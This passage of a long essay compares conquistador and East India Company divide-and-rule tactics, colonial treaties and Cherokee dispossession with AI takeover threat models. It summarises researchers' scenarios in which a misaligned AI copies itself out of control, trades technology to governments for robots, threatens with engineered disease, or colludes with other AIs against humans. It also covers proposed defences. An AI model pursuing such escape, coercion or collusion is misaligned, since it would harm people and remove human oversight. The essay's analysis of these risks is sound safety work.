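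Historians were slow to credit these allies. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that conquistadors' letters and memoirs presented their exploitation as a just war. Writers who wanted to justify themselves and win royal rewards had little reason to share credit. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) calls the native and African fighters "invisible warriors" and treats the search for native allies as a standard procedure of Spanish conquest.

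According to Restall, Cortés brought 200 native Cubans to Mexico in 1519, and Pedro de Alvarado took thousands of Nahuas, the people of central Mexico, to Guatemala in 1524. There Alvarado used two rival Maya groups, the Kaqchikel and the K'iche', against each other. Both groups had already sent ambassadors to the Spaniards in Mexico City. When Manco besieged Cuzco in 1536, the Spaniards inside had fewer than 1,000 Andean allies at first. That number grew to more than 4,000 as two of Manco's brothers and other Inca nobles changed sides. Restall thinks Manco would probably have won if they had not.

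In Yucatán, the Montejo family led the Spanish invasion and looked for a similar rivalry, but had to rely on a series of unreliable alliances with local Maya dynasties that each controlled only a small area. The Spaniards never gained control of the whole peninsula. They had much the same weapons as Cortés, so the difference in outcome supports the view that native allies were central to his success. But the comparison isn't a clean test, because Yucatán also differed from central Mexico in geography and wealth.

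Tlaxcala did better out of the conquest than the Aztecs did. It kept its own governing council, its leaders sent delegations to the king to defend their privileges, and the Crown gave the province favored status. But it still came under Spanish rule. It had helped destroy the Aztec empire, the only nearby power it might have turned to against Spain.

### How the East India Company grew

The East India Company took longer to conquer India, and it relied on money as much as on allies. Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers at Plassey in 1757, more than 2,000 of them Indian. Most of the nawab's far larger army did not fight, because Mir Jafar and other commanders held their men back. The Jagat Seths, a banking family that had lent to both the nawabs and the Company, supported the plot against the nawab.

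Bengal's taxes then paid for more Indian soldiers, called sepoys. William Dalrymple argues in *The Anarchy* (2019) that Indian bankers preferred to lend to the Company because it repaid its debts. With regular revenue and good credit, the Company could usually pay its soldiers on time, while many Indian rulers fell months behind. By the early 1800s its army had nearly 200,000 men, most of them Indian. The Company's directors and employees disagreed about conquest, but both depended on Indian lenders and recruits.

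Indian states could still have defeated the Company if they had acted together, and they briefly united in 1780, when Mysore, Hyderabad and the main Maratha leaders formed an alliance against it. The Marathas were a group of allied states in western and central India that were often at odds with one another. Haidar Ali of Mysore destroyed a Company force at Pollilur that September. Warren Hastings, the governor-general, responded by making concessions to Hyderabad and, in 1782, a separate peace with the Marathas. This left Mysore to fight on with only some help from France.

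From 1798 Richard Wellesley pressed Indian rulers to sign treaties that made this kind of alliance very difficult. A ruler who signed had to pay for Company troops in his territory, stop negotiating with other states on his own, and dismiss any European officers whom the Company considered hostile. Hyderabad signed first and disbanded a large French-led corps. Its ruler gave up the freedom to switch allies in exchange for protection from his neighbors. The following year Hyderabad's troops helped the Company conquer Mysore.

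The Marathas' rivalries gave Wellesley his next opportunity. In 1802 Yashwantrao Holkar defeated the Peshwa, the head of the Maratha alliance. The Peshwa fled to the Company and accepted one of these treaties. Two other Maratha rulers fought the Company in 1803, but Holkar stayed out. The Company defeated them, then went to war with Holkar in 1804.

This method worked as long as each Indian ruler was more afraid of a neighbor than of the Company when it made its offer, even if few of them thought it was generous.

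### Why the splitting mostly went one way

Kokotajlo asked why no ambitious local ruler had divided the conquistadors and prevailed. Part of the answer is that local rulers did try. Moctezuma negotiated with Narváez, Manco negotiated with Almagro, and Paullu did quite well by moving from one winning Spanish faction to the next, but none of them drove the Spaniards out.

A more important reason is that Spaniards had more to lose by changing sides. A Tlaxcalan who joined Cortés stayed among his own people and gained an ally against an old enemy. A Spaniard who joined the Aztecs against other Spaniards committed treason, and could not expect to go home or keep any property that Spanish law recognized. Gonzalo Guerrero, a shipwrecked sailor who married into a Maya family and reportedly died fighting for them, is famous because so few others did the same. The conquistadors could betray one another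 at little risk as long as each still hoped for a royal pardon, as Manco's guests did.

This makes Kokotajlo's guess that the conquistadors were "united in the ways that mattered" somewhat more specific. They shared a king whose approval turned plunder into lawful property. They had different aims and often disobeyed his orders, but a man who had quarreled with his captain could still appeal to Spain, and he usually stood to gain more from that than from anything a native ruler could offer.

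India offers a test of this explanation. Indian rulers recruited European officers, many of them very capable, by paying them well, but they could not match a safe retirement in Europe. When war came in 1803, the Company offered to look after British officers who left Maratha service, and many accepted. The French commander of the main Maratha army also surrendered and went over to the British.

Rivalries between states were easier to exploit than rivalries within one. A French officer who armed the Haudenosaunee against the British was serving his own king, so he could help them without betraying his own side. The Spaniards in Mexico quarreled with each other but served the same crown, and the Aztecs had no French or English army there to turn to.

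These cases also support Kokotajlo's own explanation, that the conquistadors had more experience. Moctezuma had known Cortés for about a year when Narváez landed, while the Haudenosaunee had dealt with Europeans for most of a century before 1701. Information was also one-sided in Mexico. Cortés spoke to local leaders through Malintzin, an enslaved Nahua woman who became his interpreter, but those leaders had few ways to approach individual Spaniards without his knowledge.

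Reputation also helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their first audiences because they claimed to represent a powerful state. That claim was partly false for Cortés, who was then defying the governor, but ships kept arriving, which made it look true. The Aztecs had no distant ally they could threaten to bring in.

### AI systems among rival humans

In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman compares an AI takeover to the conquest of Mexico. Local allies did most of the fighting there, so he thinks it plausible that human factions, each seeking the best result for itself, would do much of the work of subjugating humanity.

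His main example is an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control and approaches a country that is behind in AI. It offers technology in exchange for workers, server farms and robots that the AI controls. Some of the benefits would be immediate and easy to check, which would matter to a government that did not trust the AI's long-term promises. The AI could also point out that another country might accept if this one refused.

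Patel replied that he could hardly imagine a government stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, although an AI posing as a human organization might fool one. Shulman answered that an AI could claim to be harmless and argue that treating its helpers well would require little sacrifice from it. It could combine this offer with threats, for example by spreading a deadly disease and giving the cure only to those who surrendered. He added that persuasion has limits and that people resist it.

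An AI with better technology might need fewer allies than Cortés did. Shulman cites the Iraq wars, in which he thinks American forces inflicted about 100 losses for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were better aimed. An AI that could give one country a comparable advantage would not have to win over most of humanity.

Patel has described the same danger, using the Company as his example. In a conversation with the economist Noah Smith and the investor Erik Torenberg, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*, he says he worries about "the AI playing us off each other rather than us playing the AIs off". He compares the AI's human partners to Indian provinces that the Company used against one another until people realized that it controlled India. He also mentions the conquistadors, whose conquests were much faster. The transcript appears to be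 of the recording that Torenberg, Smith and Patel (2025) published as *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy*.

At the start of these scenarios the AI is the weaker party, with no army or territory of its own, so the conditions for playing rivals off against each other apply to it. Its position would be more like that of the Haudenosaunee, or of the Company when it still petitioned Mughal officials for trading rights. Rival governments of similar strength already exist. They would need what the AI offered if the AI was well ahead of the other systems available to them, and the countries furthest behind would need it most.

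Switching sides would be easier for an AI than for any people in these histories. A Haudenosaunee warrior could not fight for France and Britain on the same day, but an AI can run copies in two countries at once and sell its services to both. Each government could then fear that its rival was getting more. But the copies would still run on machines that people could shut down, and a government that discovered the double dealing might do so.

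The AI would find unity on its own side the hardest condition to control. If a country can get similar technology from an obedient AI system, or from another misaligned one on better terms, the first AI can demand less in return, as happens with the leftover village. So one practical defense may be for a leading country to share safe AI systems with poorer countries, which would then have less reason to deal with a dangerous one.

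Governments could also agree not to make deals with an AI. Shulman says all the major powers have an obvious interest in preventing an AI from overthrowing them, but that mutual distrust might stop them from acting on it. Britain and France distrusted each other in 1896 and still promised not to seek advantages in central Siam. But each could see whether the other's troops had entered the region, whereas a secret agreement with an AI might leave no such sign.

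Patel's worry does not require AI to be a single actor, because the East India Company was one of several European powers in India and many Indian rulers dealt with its competitors. One capable AI faction would be enough to start what Patel fears. If several factions wanted human partners, people might get better terms for a while, as Indian rulers did when both French and British officers wanted their money.

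### Human offers to AI factions

The opposite hope is that people could play AI systems off against one another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this idea, although its title points to the opposite outcome. AI systems whose aims conflict with humanity's probably also have aims that conflict with one another's. People could therefore make it in each system's interest to cooperate with humans and expose the others, for instance by having one system supervise another.

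Two researchers on AI risk, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, debated a version of this question in July 2025. A post by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prompted the debate. Buterin criticized AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others that can end with AI systems killing everyone, and suggested that local security forces might resist a takeover if they did not all depend on one AI. Kokotajlo reposted the piece for discussion in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*.

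Finnveden replied that even AI systems with separate histories might all turn out misaligned, then collude (coordinate against the people they work for) and share the gains. Davidson asked why they would make deals only with one another. If a single faction sided with humans, it could "dob in all the others" (inform on them). Unlike the AI systems, humans could make their offers openly.

Finnveden, who had written in favor of offering deals to AI systems, doubted that such deals would reliably prevent a takeover. He expected widely deployed systems far smarter than people to find ways to communicate with each other. He thought people were unlikely to make them a believable offer of a large share of future resources. At some level of AI ability, people could no longer judge which faction was telling the truth about the others, or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge.

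Davidson and Finnveden disagreed most about promises. Davidson argued that humans can rely on courts and contracts, whereas AI conspirators would have less reason to trust one another because they would be planning to break the law and lie. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after victory. Finnveden answered that AI systems might not need to trust one another if they arranged for each faction to keep some power after the takeover. He also thought it less than 50% likely that humans would offer enough, even if doing so would save them.

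Omichund, a Calcutta merchant in the conspiracy behind Plassey, was in the position Davidson describes. He demanded a large share of the nawab's treasure and threatened to expose the plot if he did not get it. Clive had two versions of the treaty with Mir Jafar drawn up. The false one, on red paper, promised Omichund his money, and someone forged an admiral's signature on it because the admiral would not sign. After the victory, Clive's side told Omichund that he would get nothing.

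Davidson was right about such promises in this case, since Omichund could not enforce his. But the worthless promise still kept him quiet. The nawab might not have been able to make a better offer, because Omichund had to wonder what a ruler would do with a man who had just confessed to plotting against him. AI systems might be harder to deceive than Omichund was, but an AI informer would face the same uncertainty about the people it confessed to.

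How much humans would have to offer depends on how the AI values resources. Davidson pointed out that a system with diminishing returns, which values each additional gain less, might settle for a small share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover attempt has a 0.3 chance of success and would give one AI faction a tenth of all resources if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the faction values resources in proportion to their amount, the attempt is worth 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so humans must offer it a guaranteed share of more than 3 percent. If it values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good, the attempt is worth 0.3 × √0.1 ≈ 0.095, and any guaranteed share above about 0.9 percent is worth more to it.

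Those figures assume that the faction fully trusts the offer. If it thinks humans will keep their word only half the time, the proportional faction wants 6 percent instead of 3, and the faction with diminishing returns wants about 3.6 percent instead of 0.9, four times as much. A believable promise is therefore especially valuable with the systems that would settle for the least.

Davidson said that a few people could make such an offer without persuading all of humanity. Finnveden agreed in part, since some systems might be content with "a big bitcoin wallet", but he doubted that a few individuals could give AI systems rights that others would not later take away. The condition of unity among the weak matters here because a faction that makes a deal with one company may worry that a government will cancel it, or may find a second group of humans who ask for less information in return. Spain's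 native allies had similar trouble with Spanish promises, because captains, officials and the Crown did not always honor one another's commitments.

Humans have leverage over AI systems as long as people run the power plants and chip factories those systems need, and can retrain or delete a model. That leverage would shrink as robots took over the work. Threats might also affect AI systems less than people. Shulman told Patel that training constantly creates and destroys instances, so the goals that survive training may not include much concern for any one instance's survival. An offer to spare an informer would then have little effect unless it also served the informer's other aims.

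AI systems that plot together could find it harder than human plotters to stop one another from informing, for a reason Shulman gives elsewhere in the interview. Developers can repeatedly reward a model for revealing evidence of a conspiracy, and training adjusts the model to earn that reward. Authorities have never been able to alter the brains of human revolutionaries in this way. The argument is weaker if the systems have already taken over the computers used to train them, and much of Shulman's scenario depends on that possibility.

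An informer must also have evidence that people can understand. Davidson thought some evidence would be clear enough, such as a model trying to copy itself off the company's computers. He conceded that conspirators could choose plans too complicated for another AI to explain to humans, but noted that having to do so would at least limit their choices. Finnveden was more pessimistic because of known problems with debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. These include information the judge cannot check and arguments too tangled to follow.

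Even an informer that tells the truth could be in the same position as Manco's guests. A weak AI faction that takes refuge with humans may know a great deal about the stronger factions, but it has reason to betray its hosts if those factions begin to win and offer to take it back. Humans would do better to make their offers early, while the factions are still close in strength and none can protect a defector from the rest.

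Kokotajlo asked Davidson to write a five-page scenario showing how the hopeful version could happen. In Kokotajlo's own scenario, a rival to the leading American AI would not help, because its Chinese developer had raced just as hard and its systems were misaligned too. American leaders would not trust its advice anyway. He imagines the leading systems absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors until only an American and a Chinese center of power remain. He wrote that if those two then made a deal, "the whole rest of the world gets cut out".

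## How divided colonizers still dispossessed the same people

European powers often made the kind of deal Kokotajlo fears, in which rivals settle their differences at everyone else's expense. Even without such a deal, colonists acting on their own, and sometimes against orders, took land that their governments had promised to leave alone.

### Treaties about other people's land

In June 1494, Spain and Portugal agreed at Tordesillas to divide the non-Christian lands that their sailors might reach. They drew a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, and agreed that Spain could claim lands to the west and Portugal lands to the east. Neither government knew who lived in most of these places. Agreement was easier because neither had to give up much that it already held. Their claims later conflicted in Asia, and in 1529 Portugal paid 350,000 ducats for Spain to give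 up its claim to the Spice Islands, which local sultans ruled. France and England had not signed the treaty and ignored the line. Spain and Portugal mostly respected it, which is one reason the Aztecs had no Portuguese captain to ask for help against Spain in 1520.

In the 1763 Treaty of Paris, which ended a long war with Britain, France gave up Canada and its claims east of the Mississippi, except for New Orleans. Native nations held most of that land, and many of them had fought for France. Britain had not conquered them, and nobody invited them to the negotiations.

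Twenty years later, another treaty at Paris ended the American Revolution. Britain gave the United States all the land between the Great Lakes and Florida as far west as the Mississippi. The treaty did not mention the native nations living there, some of which were Britain's allies. The British commander at Niagara reported that his Haudenosaunee allies could not believe the king would cede land that was not his. American officials treated the Ohio nations as having lost the war alongside Britain. They demanded huge areas of the Ohio Country as compensation, as Windisch (2018) recounts.

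The Ohio nations formed an alliance, and in 1791 they killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle. Britain still held several forts in the region and sent the alliance supplies. But when the Americans defeated the alliance at Fallen Timbers in 1794, the commander of a nearby British fort shut its gates against the fleeing warriors, because letting them in could have started a war with the United States. Britain agreed that November to give up the forts. In 1814, after another war with the Americans, British negotiators asked for a native buffer state south of the Great Lakes, then dropped the demand when the Americans refused. Britain and the United States were rivals throughout these years, but each time Britain valued peace with the Americans more than its allies' land.

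Fourteen governments sent delegates to the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, which discussed claims in Africa. None of the delegates represented an African people. The American delegate, John Kasson, proposed that the powers recognize the right of native peoples to consent before anyone took their land. The chairman replied that this raised delicate questions, and the conference moved on. Its final act required a power that claimed new territory on the African coast to notify the other signatories and to keep enough authority there to protect existing rights. Governments did most of the partitioning of the continent in later treaties with one another, not in the act itself.

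In 1890 many of the same powers agreed at Brussels to restrict the sale of modern guns across most of tropical Africa, as part of a campaign against the slave trade. Guns still got through, because each power could gain by arming a rival's enemy. Emperor Menelik of Ethiopia bought large numbers of rifles from European suppliers, some of them Italian, and beat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Rivals who agree to exclude a weaker people still have to stop one another from cheating, which is harder when the agreement restricts sales than when it only sets borders.

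### A rule among the buyers

The *doctrine of discovery* held that the first Christian power to reach a country had the sole right to acquire it from the people who lived there. U.S. Chief Justice John Marshall gave the best-known account of it in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). Thomas Johnson and others had bought land from the Piankeshaw people in 1775, and William M'Intosh had later bought what was supposedly the same land from the United States. Marshall ruled for M'Intosh because private buyers could not acquire title from native nations.

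According to Marshall, European governments all wanted American land and needed a rule to keep them from fighting each other for it. The rule they adopted gave the discovering nation title against other European governments. The native people could keep living on their land, but could sell it only to that nation. Marshall called the idea of turning discovery into conquest extravagant, but said an American court could not question it.

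No native nation was a party to the case. The law professor Eric Kades later found that the two claims did not overlap on the map, so there may have been no real dispute. In *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), he argues that the rule helped colonizers acquire land cheaply by preventing them from bidding against each other. In an invented example, a tract is worth 100 to each of two buyers and 30 to its owners. Competition would raise the price to nearly 100, but if only one buyer is allowed, it can offer slightly more than 30. The rule therefore takes up to 70 from the sellers without violence. The sole buyer can lower the price further by waiting until nearby settlers have driven away the game.

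### Settlers who crossed the line

A rule among governments restrains settlers only if the governments enforce it. In October 1763, George III issued a proclamation barring colonists from settling west of the Appalachian Mountains, mainly to avoid another expensive frontier war. His soldiers sometimes evicted squatters and burned their cabins, but many families came back. George Washington, then a Virginia planter, told his land agent in 1767 that he considered the proclamation only a temporary measure to calm the Indians, and asked him to look for good land beyond the boundary. In 1774 Virginia's governor, Lord Dunmore, told the British government that no government in America could restrain the colonists. Dunmore was speculating in western land himself, so this claim was also a convenient excuse.

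*Great Power Competition for North America* describes how American expansion passed one boundary after another, from the Appalachians to the Mississippi and then to a "permanent Indian frontier" that did not last. Nobody had to plan this, because if one family obeyed the law and stayed east of the line, another could still take the land from its owners. Even if each of 100 families independently has only a 5 percent chance of crossing, the chance that none crosses is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent.

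In 1791 the United States guaranteed the Cherokee, in writing, all the land they had not ceded. But in 1802 it also promised Georgia that it would acquire the native land within the state once it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. By the 1820s the Cherokee had stopped selling. After prospectors found gold on Cherokee land, Georgia declared Cherokee law void from June 1830, and it later distributed the land to white Georgians by lottery. Congress passed a law to promote removal in 1830. Five years later, a small Cherokee faction, acting without the authority of the Cherokee government, signed a treaty that gave up the homeland. The Senate ratified it with the minimum number of votes required, and in 1838 the army drove out about 16,000 people. Historians often estimate that 4,000 died.

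Washington sometimes broke its word by choice rather than out of weakness. When South Carolina refused to collect federal tariffs in 1832, President Andrew Jackson threatened it with force and Congress authorized him to use it. He did not threaten Georgia, because he, like Georgia, wanted the Cherokee gone. Federal weakness is also disputed for the 1780s. The historian Geoffrey Perret wrote that Congress "looked on helplessly" as settlers raided native villages, but History News Network's *History That Isn't* is skeptical and points out that he describes an aggressive federal response on his next page. Britain before 1775 is a better example of a government that could not control its own people.

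A promise that a government cannot keep is worth little more to the other side than one it does not intend to keep. In the bargaining model that Goldstein applies to AI, two evenly matched sides that would destroy a fifth of the prize by fighting each expect to get 0.4 of it from war. A native nation would therefore gain from a treaty that left it half the land. But if squatters will take another 0.2 within a few years despite the treaty, the nation will end up with 0.3, so it does better to fight now. It would need a treaty that gave it more than 0.6 to prefer peace. That would leave the government with less than 0.4, so a government that considered only its own share under the treaty would rather fight. A government that expected to benefit from the squatters would have little reason to stop them.

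### "Raid or Trade?"

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Anderson and McChesney adapted theories about lawsuits to try to explain why the United States moved from buying native land to fighting for it. In their model, as summarized in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, two parties with conflicting claims to land each decide whether to press the claim or give it up. If both press, they can negotiate or fight. Fighting uses up lives and money, so both should normally prefer a settlement, just as most people who sue each other settle before trial. Frequent fighting therefore needs an explanation.

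Their explanation depends on who pays for the fighting. Before the United States had a large standing army, settlers usually had to fight for native land themselves or rely on a local militia. Once the army did the fighting, settlers and railroad companies could take the land while other people bore much of the cost. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this affects the choice between buying land and taking it by force. The land is worth 100 to the settlers and 60 to its owners, who agree to sell it for 60. Taking it by force costs the attackers 80.

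| | Settlers | Taxpayers and soldiers | Native owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | +40 | 0 | 0 | +40 |
| Raid at the settlers' own cost | +20 | 0 | −60 | −40 |
| Raid, with the army bearing 60 of the cost | +80 | −60 | −60 | −40 |

Settlers buy when they would have to pay for a war themselves and raid when they have an army, though the total loss from war is the same either way. The threat of war also lowers the purchase price, because owners who expect to lose everything in a war will accept less than 60.

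Anderson and McChesney add that a standing army creates professional soldiers who benefit personally from war even if the population as a whole loses. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes them on this point in an article that blames the government for most frontier violence. The article also cites their report that Thomas Jefferson found negotiation had been the main way of acquiring native land, and it gives a total of about $800 million paid for such land by the twentieth century.

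The data broadly fit this story. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney's summary that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and became much more frequent after the army grew during the Civil War. *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)* (Birzer, 2017) reports that a regression in Anderson's 1995 book attributed almost 11 additional battles a year to the Mexican War of the 1840s and about 25 to the Civil War.

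Both wars coincided with other changes that could also have increased the number of battles. The Mexican War added an enormous territory whose peoples had signed no treaties with the United States, and gold brought a rush of settlers to California almost at once. After the Civil War, railroads carried migrants onto the Plains. We cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the army's size by looking only at the number of battles. It is also uncertain when the standing army began. Tierney's summary places its start in the 1840s, and the Independent Institute places it in 1865. Windisch thinks the defeat in Ohio in 1791 had already persuaded American politicians that they needed a standing army.

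Treaties are also a poor measure of peaceful trade. Only a faction of the Cherokee signed the 1835 treaty, and soldiers had to drive most of the nation from its land. The Hoover Institution counts about 375 treaties between the United States and native nations, and says that none ended well for the tribes. Congress stopped making these treaties in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented paying for terms that only the Senate could approve. Officials kept negotiating but called the results "agreements".

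*Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier* (Allen, W. Anderson and Diao, 2026) compiles violent encounters involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. Deaths were concentrated in California and the Southwest between 1840 and 1870. To estimate the effect of settlers' arrival, the study uses mine discoveries, which drew settlers early to places they might not otherwise have chosen. In contrast to earlier evidence, it finds that small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government drove most of the conflicts, and that the killing stopped once government institutions arrived.

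The two studies measure different things. One counts battles, which need an army, and the other counts killings, which a miner could commit without one. Both may be partly right about California. The historian Benjamin Madley describes in *An American Genocide* (2016) how the state borrowed more than a million dollars for militia expeditions against native people, and how Congress later reimbursed much of it. Volunteers there killed people at public expense without a large regular army. But the studies disagree about what stronger central control tends to do. In Anderson and McChesney's account it made force cheaper for settlers, while Allen and colleagues find that it ended the killing. Either account could be true even if the settlers and soldiers had no shared plan.

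### Could rival AIs leave humans out?

Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, expects AI to come from many competing suppliers, with similar abilities that improve gradually. He argues that competition already limits what the powerful can do to people, because armies hold one another in check and workers can leave bad employers. Clever AI systems would have AI competitors, and humans would have AI advisers. If a taxi firm's scheduling system stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a company or an army might stop obeying its owners, but people have long experience with similar coups by humans.

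Kokotajlo replied that Europeans fought each other constantly, yet managed to divide much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. Rival AIs with different designs, goals and owners might also "find a way to cut us out", even if they were at war with each other. He compared the AI factions and humanity to contestants who vote one another off an island. All but one of the AIs might join with humans to defeat the remaining AI. The winners would then have to choose the next loser, and humans would keep falling behind the AIs until their allies found them more trouble than help.

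He also quoted Yudkowsky, whose view differs from Hanson's description of it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals that cooperate with one another but not with humanity. He does not say that all AIs must merge into one. In this scenario, humans could not join the cooperation because they could not reliably understand the AIs' code, and so could not tell what the AIs would do.

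Kokotajlo suggested that AIs might gang up on humans as humans had on horses. Hanson replied that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against people. He pointed out that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not begin their history inside a horse society, each serving a particular horse.

Kokotajlo tried to answer this objection by imagining an island called Atlantis. In 1500, it has ancient Greek technology and coasts too steep for anyone to invade. Its people admit Europeans as workers, servants and traders, but their religion forbids them to learn European ideas. By 1800, the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. Although every European came to serve some Atlantean and the change was gradual, Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans would be foolish to expect to keep control.

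The story makes a fair case that those who start as servants may not remain servants. But it leaves out an important advantage that humans have over the Atlanteans. Developers train their AI systems and can retrain them, while the Europeans whom the Atlanteans hire already have their own language, religion and loyalties. Kokotajlo accepts that this is a huge advantage, but only if people manage to give the systems the right aims or limit what they can do.

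The Kingdom of Hawaii is a fairly close real case. Britain and France recognized its independence in 1843 and promised never to take possession of it. The United States also recognized it but did not join the promise. Hawaiian kings appointed foreigners as ministers and judges, many of whom swore allegiance to the kingdom. In January 1893 a group of businessmen and lawyers, several of them born in the islands, overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani while American marines stood nearby. Sanford Dole, who led the new government, had been a judge of the kingdom's supreme court. Britain and France kept their promise, but the United States annexed Hawaii in 1898.

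The plotters could count on a friendly power offshore, but AI systems would have no such ally unless other systems had already escaped human control. The kingdom also kept its independence for half a century after the promise, partly because its rulers had made treaties and adopted a written constitution.

### Who could go to court

Hanson is also optimistic because law protects people who could not protect themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he thinks that someone who had to move abroad would care more about finding a country where they could prosper without fear of robbery than about whether its inhabitants shared their values. He concludes that humans and robots mainly need a law that both can accept. He makes a related argument in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by computer copies of human minds. People today could rob retirees but rarely do, because they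 rely on the same laws to protect their own property. Powerful machines might leave humans' property alone for the same reason.

Kokotajlo imagines a "Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe who advises the tribe to register as a nation and sign treaties, so that the laws that keep the peace among European nations will protect it too. Kokotajlo thinks the prophet would have been "disastrously wrong".

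The Cherokee followed much the same advice. They wrote a constitution and hired excellent lawyers, and in 1831 they asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from taking over their country. The Court, under Chief Justice John Marshall, decided that the Cherokee were a "domestic dependent nation" rather than a foreign state, and therefore could not sue there. The next year Samuel Worcester, a white missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living among the Cherokee without a license, was able to appeal, and he won. Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. He also wrote that the discovery rule applied among Europeans and could not cancel the rights of people who already possessed the land. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the governor pardoned him in 1833, and kept distributing Cherokee land.

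Georgia also barred native people from testifying in most cases that involved a white person. If a white miner robbed a Cherokee farmer and only Cherokee neighbors saw it, the farmer could not prove it in a Georgia court. In 1863 Congress closed the federal Court of Claims to claims based on native treaties, so a tribe needed a special act of Congress before it could sue the government for breaking one. Meanwhile, white Americans could rely on strong courts and secure property. A legal system can keep the peace among the powerful for a long time without protecting other people.

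Native people in New Spain had much better access to courts. From the 1590s a special court in Mexico City heard their complaints about land, forced labor and abusive officials. Each native household paid a small tax to support it and could use its lawyers for little or nothing. Woodrow Borah's *Justice by Insurance* (1983) describes it as busy and useful for more than two centuries. The Crown had an interest in running it, since ruined villages paid no tribute. A judge's order could let a village keep its fields, which was an important gain even though the court did not give the country back.

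Retirees are safer than the Cherokee were, and not only because the law is useful to the strong. Retirees vote, they often have working children, and the workers who might rob them also expect to grow old. No Georgian expected to become a Cherokee, and no AI system will expect to become a human. But humans currently write the laws, and AI systems would join courts and markets that people had already built. The more those systems relied on these institutions to deal with one another, the more they would lose by overturning them. They may have easier ways to keep agreements among themselves, which would weaken Hanson's argument.

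Hanson also proposes a legal remedy for the problem that Anderson and McChesney describe. He says he would not worry much about someone else losing control of an AI if that person had enough liability insurance to pay for any damage. Insurance would make developers pay for the risks they take, which would probably make them more careful. This could work well for a crashed car or a ruined company, but it cannot work for a successful takeover, after which nobody could collect, and it does little for victims who have no right to sue.

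### Losing control without a conspiracy

Squatters took the land west of the mountains without an agreement, and AI systems might displace people in the same way. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, while governments that get most of their money from oil often listen to their citizens less.

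If AI systems did most of the work, paid for most of the government and produced most of the culture, those reasons to look after people would weaken. Each step could seem sensible to whoever took it. A company would replace its managers with AI because its competitors had, and a government would let AI draft its policies because rival governments were moving faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to worsen losses in others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to defeat laws that protected workers, while AI-made media persuaded people that the change was natural.

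In the eighteenth century, colonial merchants in what is now the southeastern United States needed Cherokee and Creek hunters to supply deerskins, so they had good reason to stay on friendly terms. By the 1820s, the deerskin trade had declined and Georgians wanted land for cotton. Some Cherokee families also grew cotton successfully, but this made white Georgians want their farms more, and Georgians did not need Cherokee cooperation to grow cotton themselves.

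In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a *multipolar failure*, a catastrophe caused by many interacting systems with none of them in control. In the main story of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions. The software works so well that it replaces the managers, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction and machines. Eventually nobody can tell whether this "production web" still benefits people, and nobody can stop it. It uses up things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

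Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is "robust" because it continues when someone removes or replaces one of the participants, and "agent-agnostic" because it does not much matter which people or machines carry it out. Squatting was similar, because when a soldier evicted one family, another could take over the land it had cleared.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected, in comments on Critch's story, that the companies' owners would not want to die. He argued that AI systems loyal to their owners would warn them and could help them agree with other owners to stop, so he thought the story depended on misaligned systems. Critch was less confident that loyal systems would be enough, because each company would still face pressure from the others.

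Colonial history gives Critch some support, since warnings alone did little to stop the settlers. Lord Normanby expected a colony in New Zealand to harm the Māori and went ahead with it, but he and the settlers would not suffer that harm themselves. In Critch's story everyone eventually suffers, including the owners, so the owners have a much stronger reason to make an agreement and keep it. The colonial precedent fits better if the owners remain comfortable and the losses fall on people who own nothing of use to the automated economy. Kulveit and colleagues would add that the owners' comfort depends on governments continuing to enforce their property rights.

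Hanson objected to this kind of worry earlier, in a 2022 essay. He writes that firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual and have taken over many roles in the past few centuries without leaving people much worse off. He also argues that fears about institutions and culture drifting in a dangerous direction are really fears about change, which could happen without AI, and that people with those fears should try to slow change in general.

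Firms and governments have always needed people to run them, so the comparison with them is less reassuring than it seems. *Gradual Disempowerment* examines what happens when that need ends. Norway offers a better reason for hope. It already had a strong parliament and independent courts when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and its government has remained accountable to voters despite the oil revenue. Most people in rich democracies would likewise enter the transition to advanced AI with votes and property, whereas the Cherokee had no vote in Georgia.

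## Would AI systems be as divided as colonizers were?

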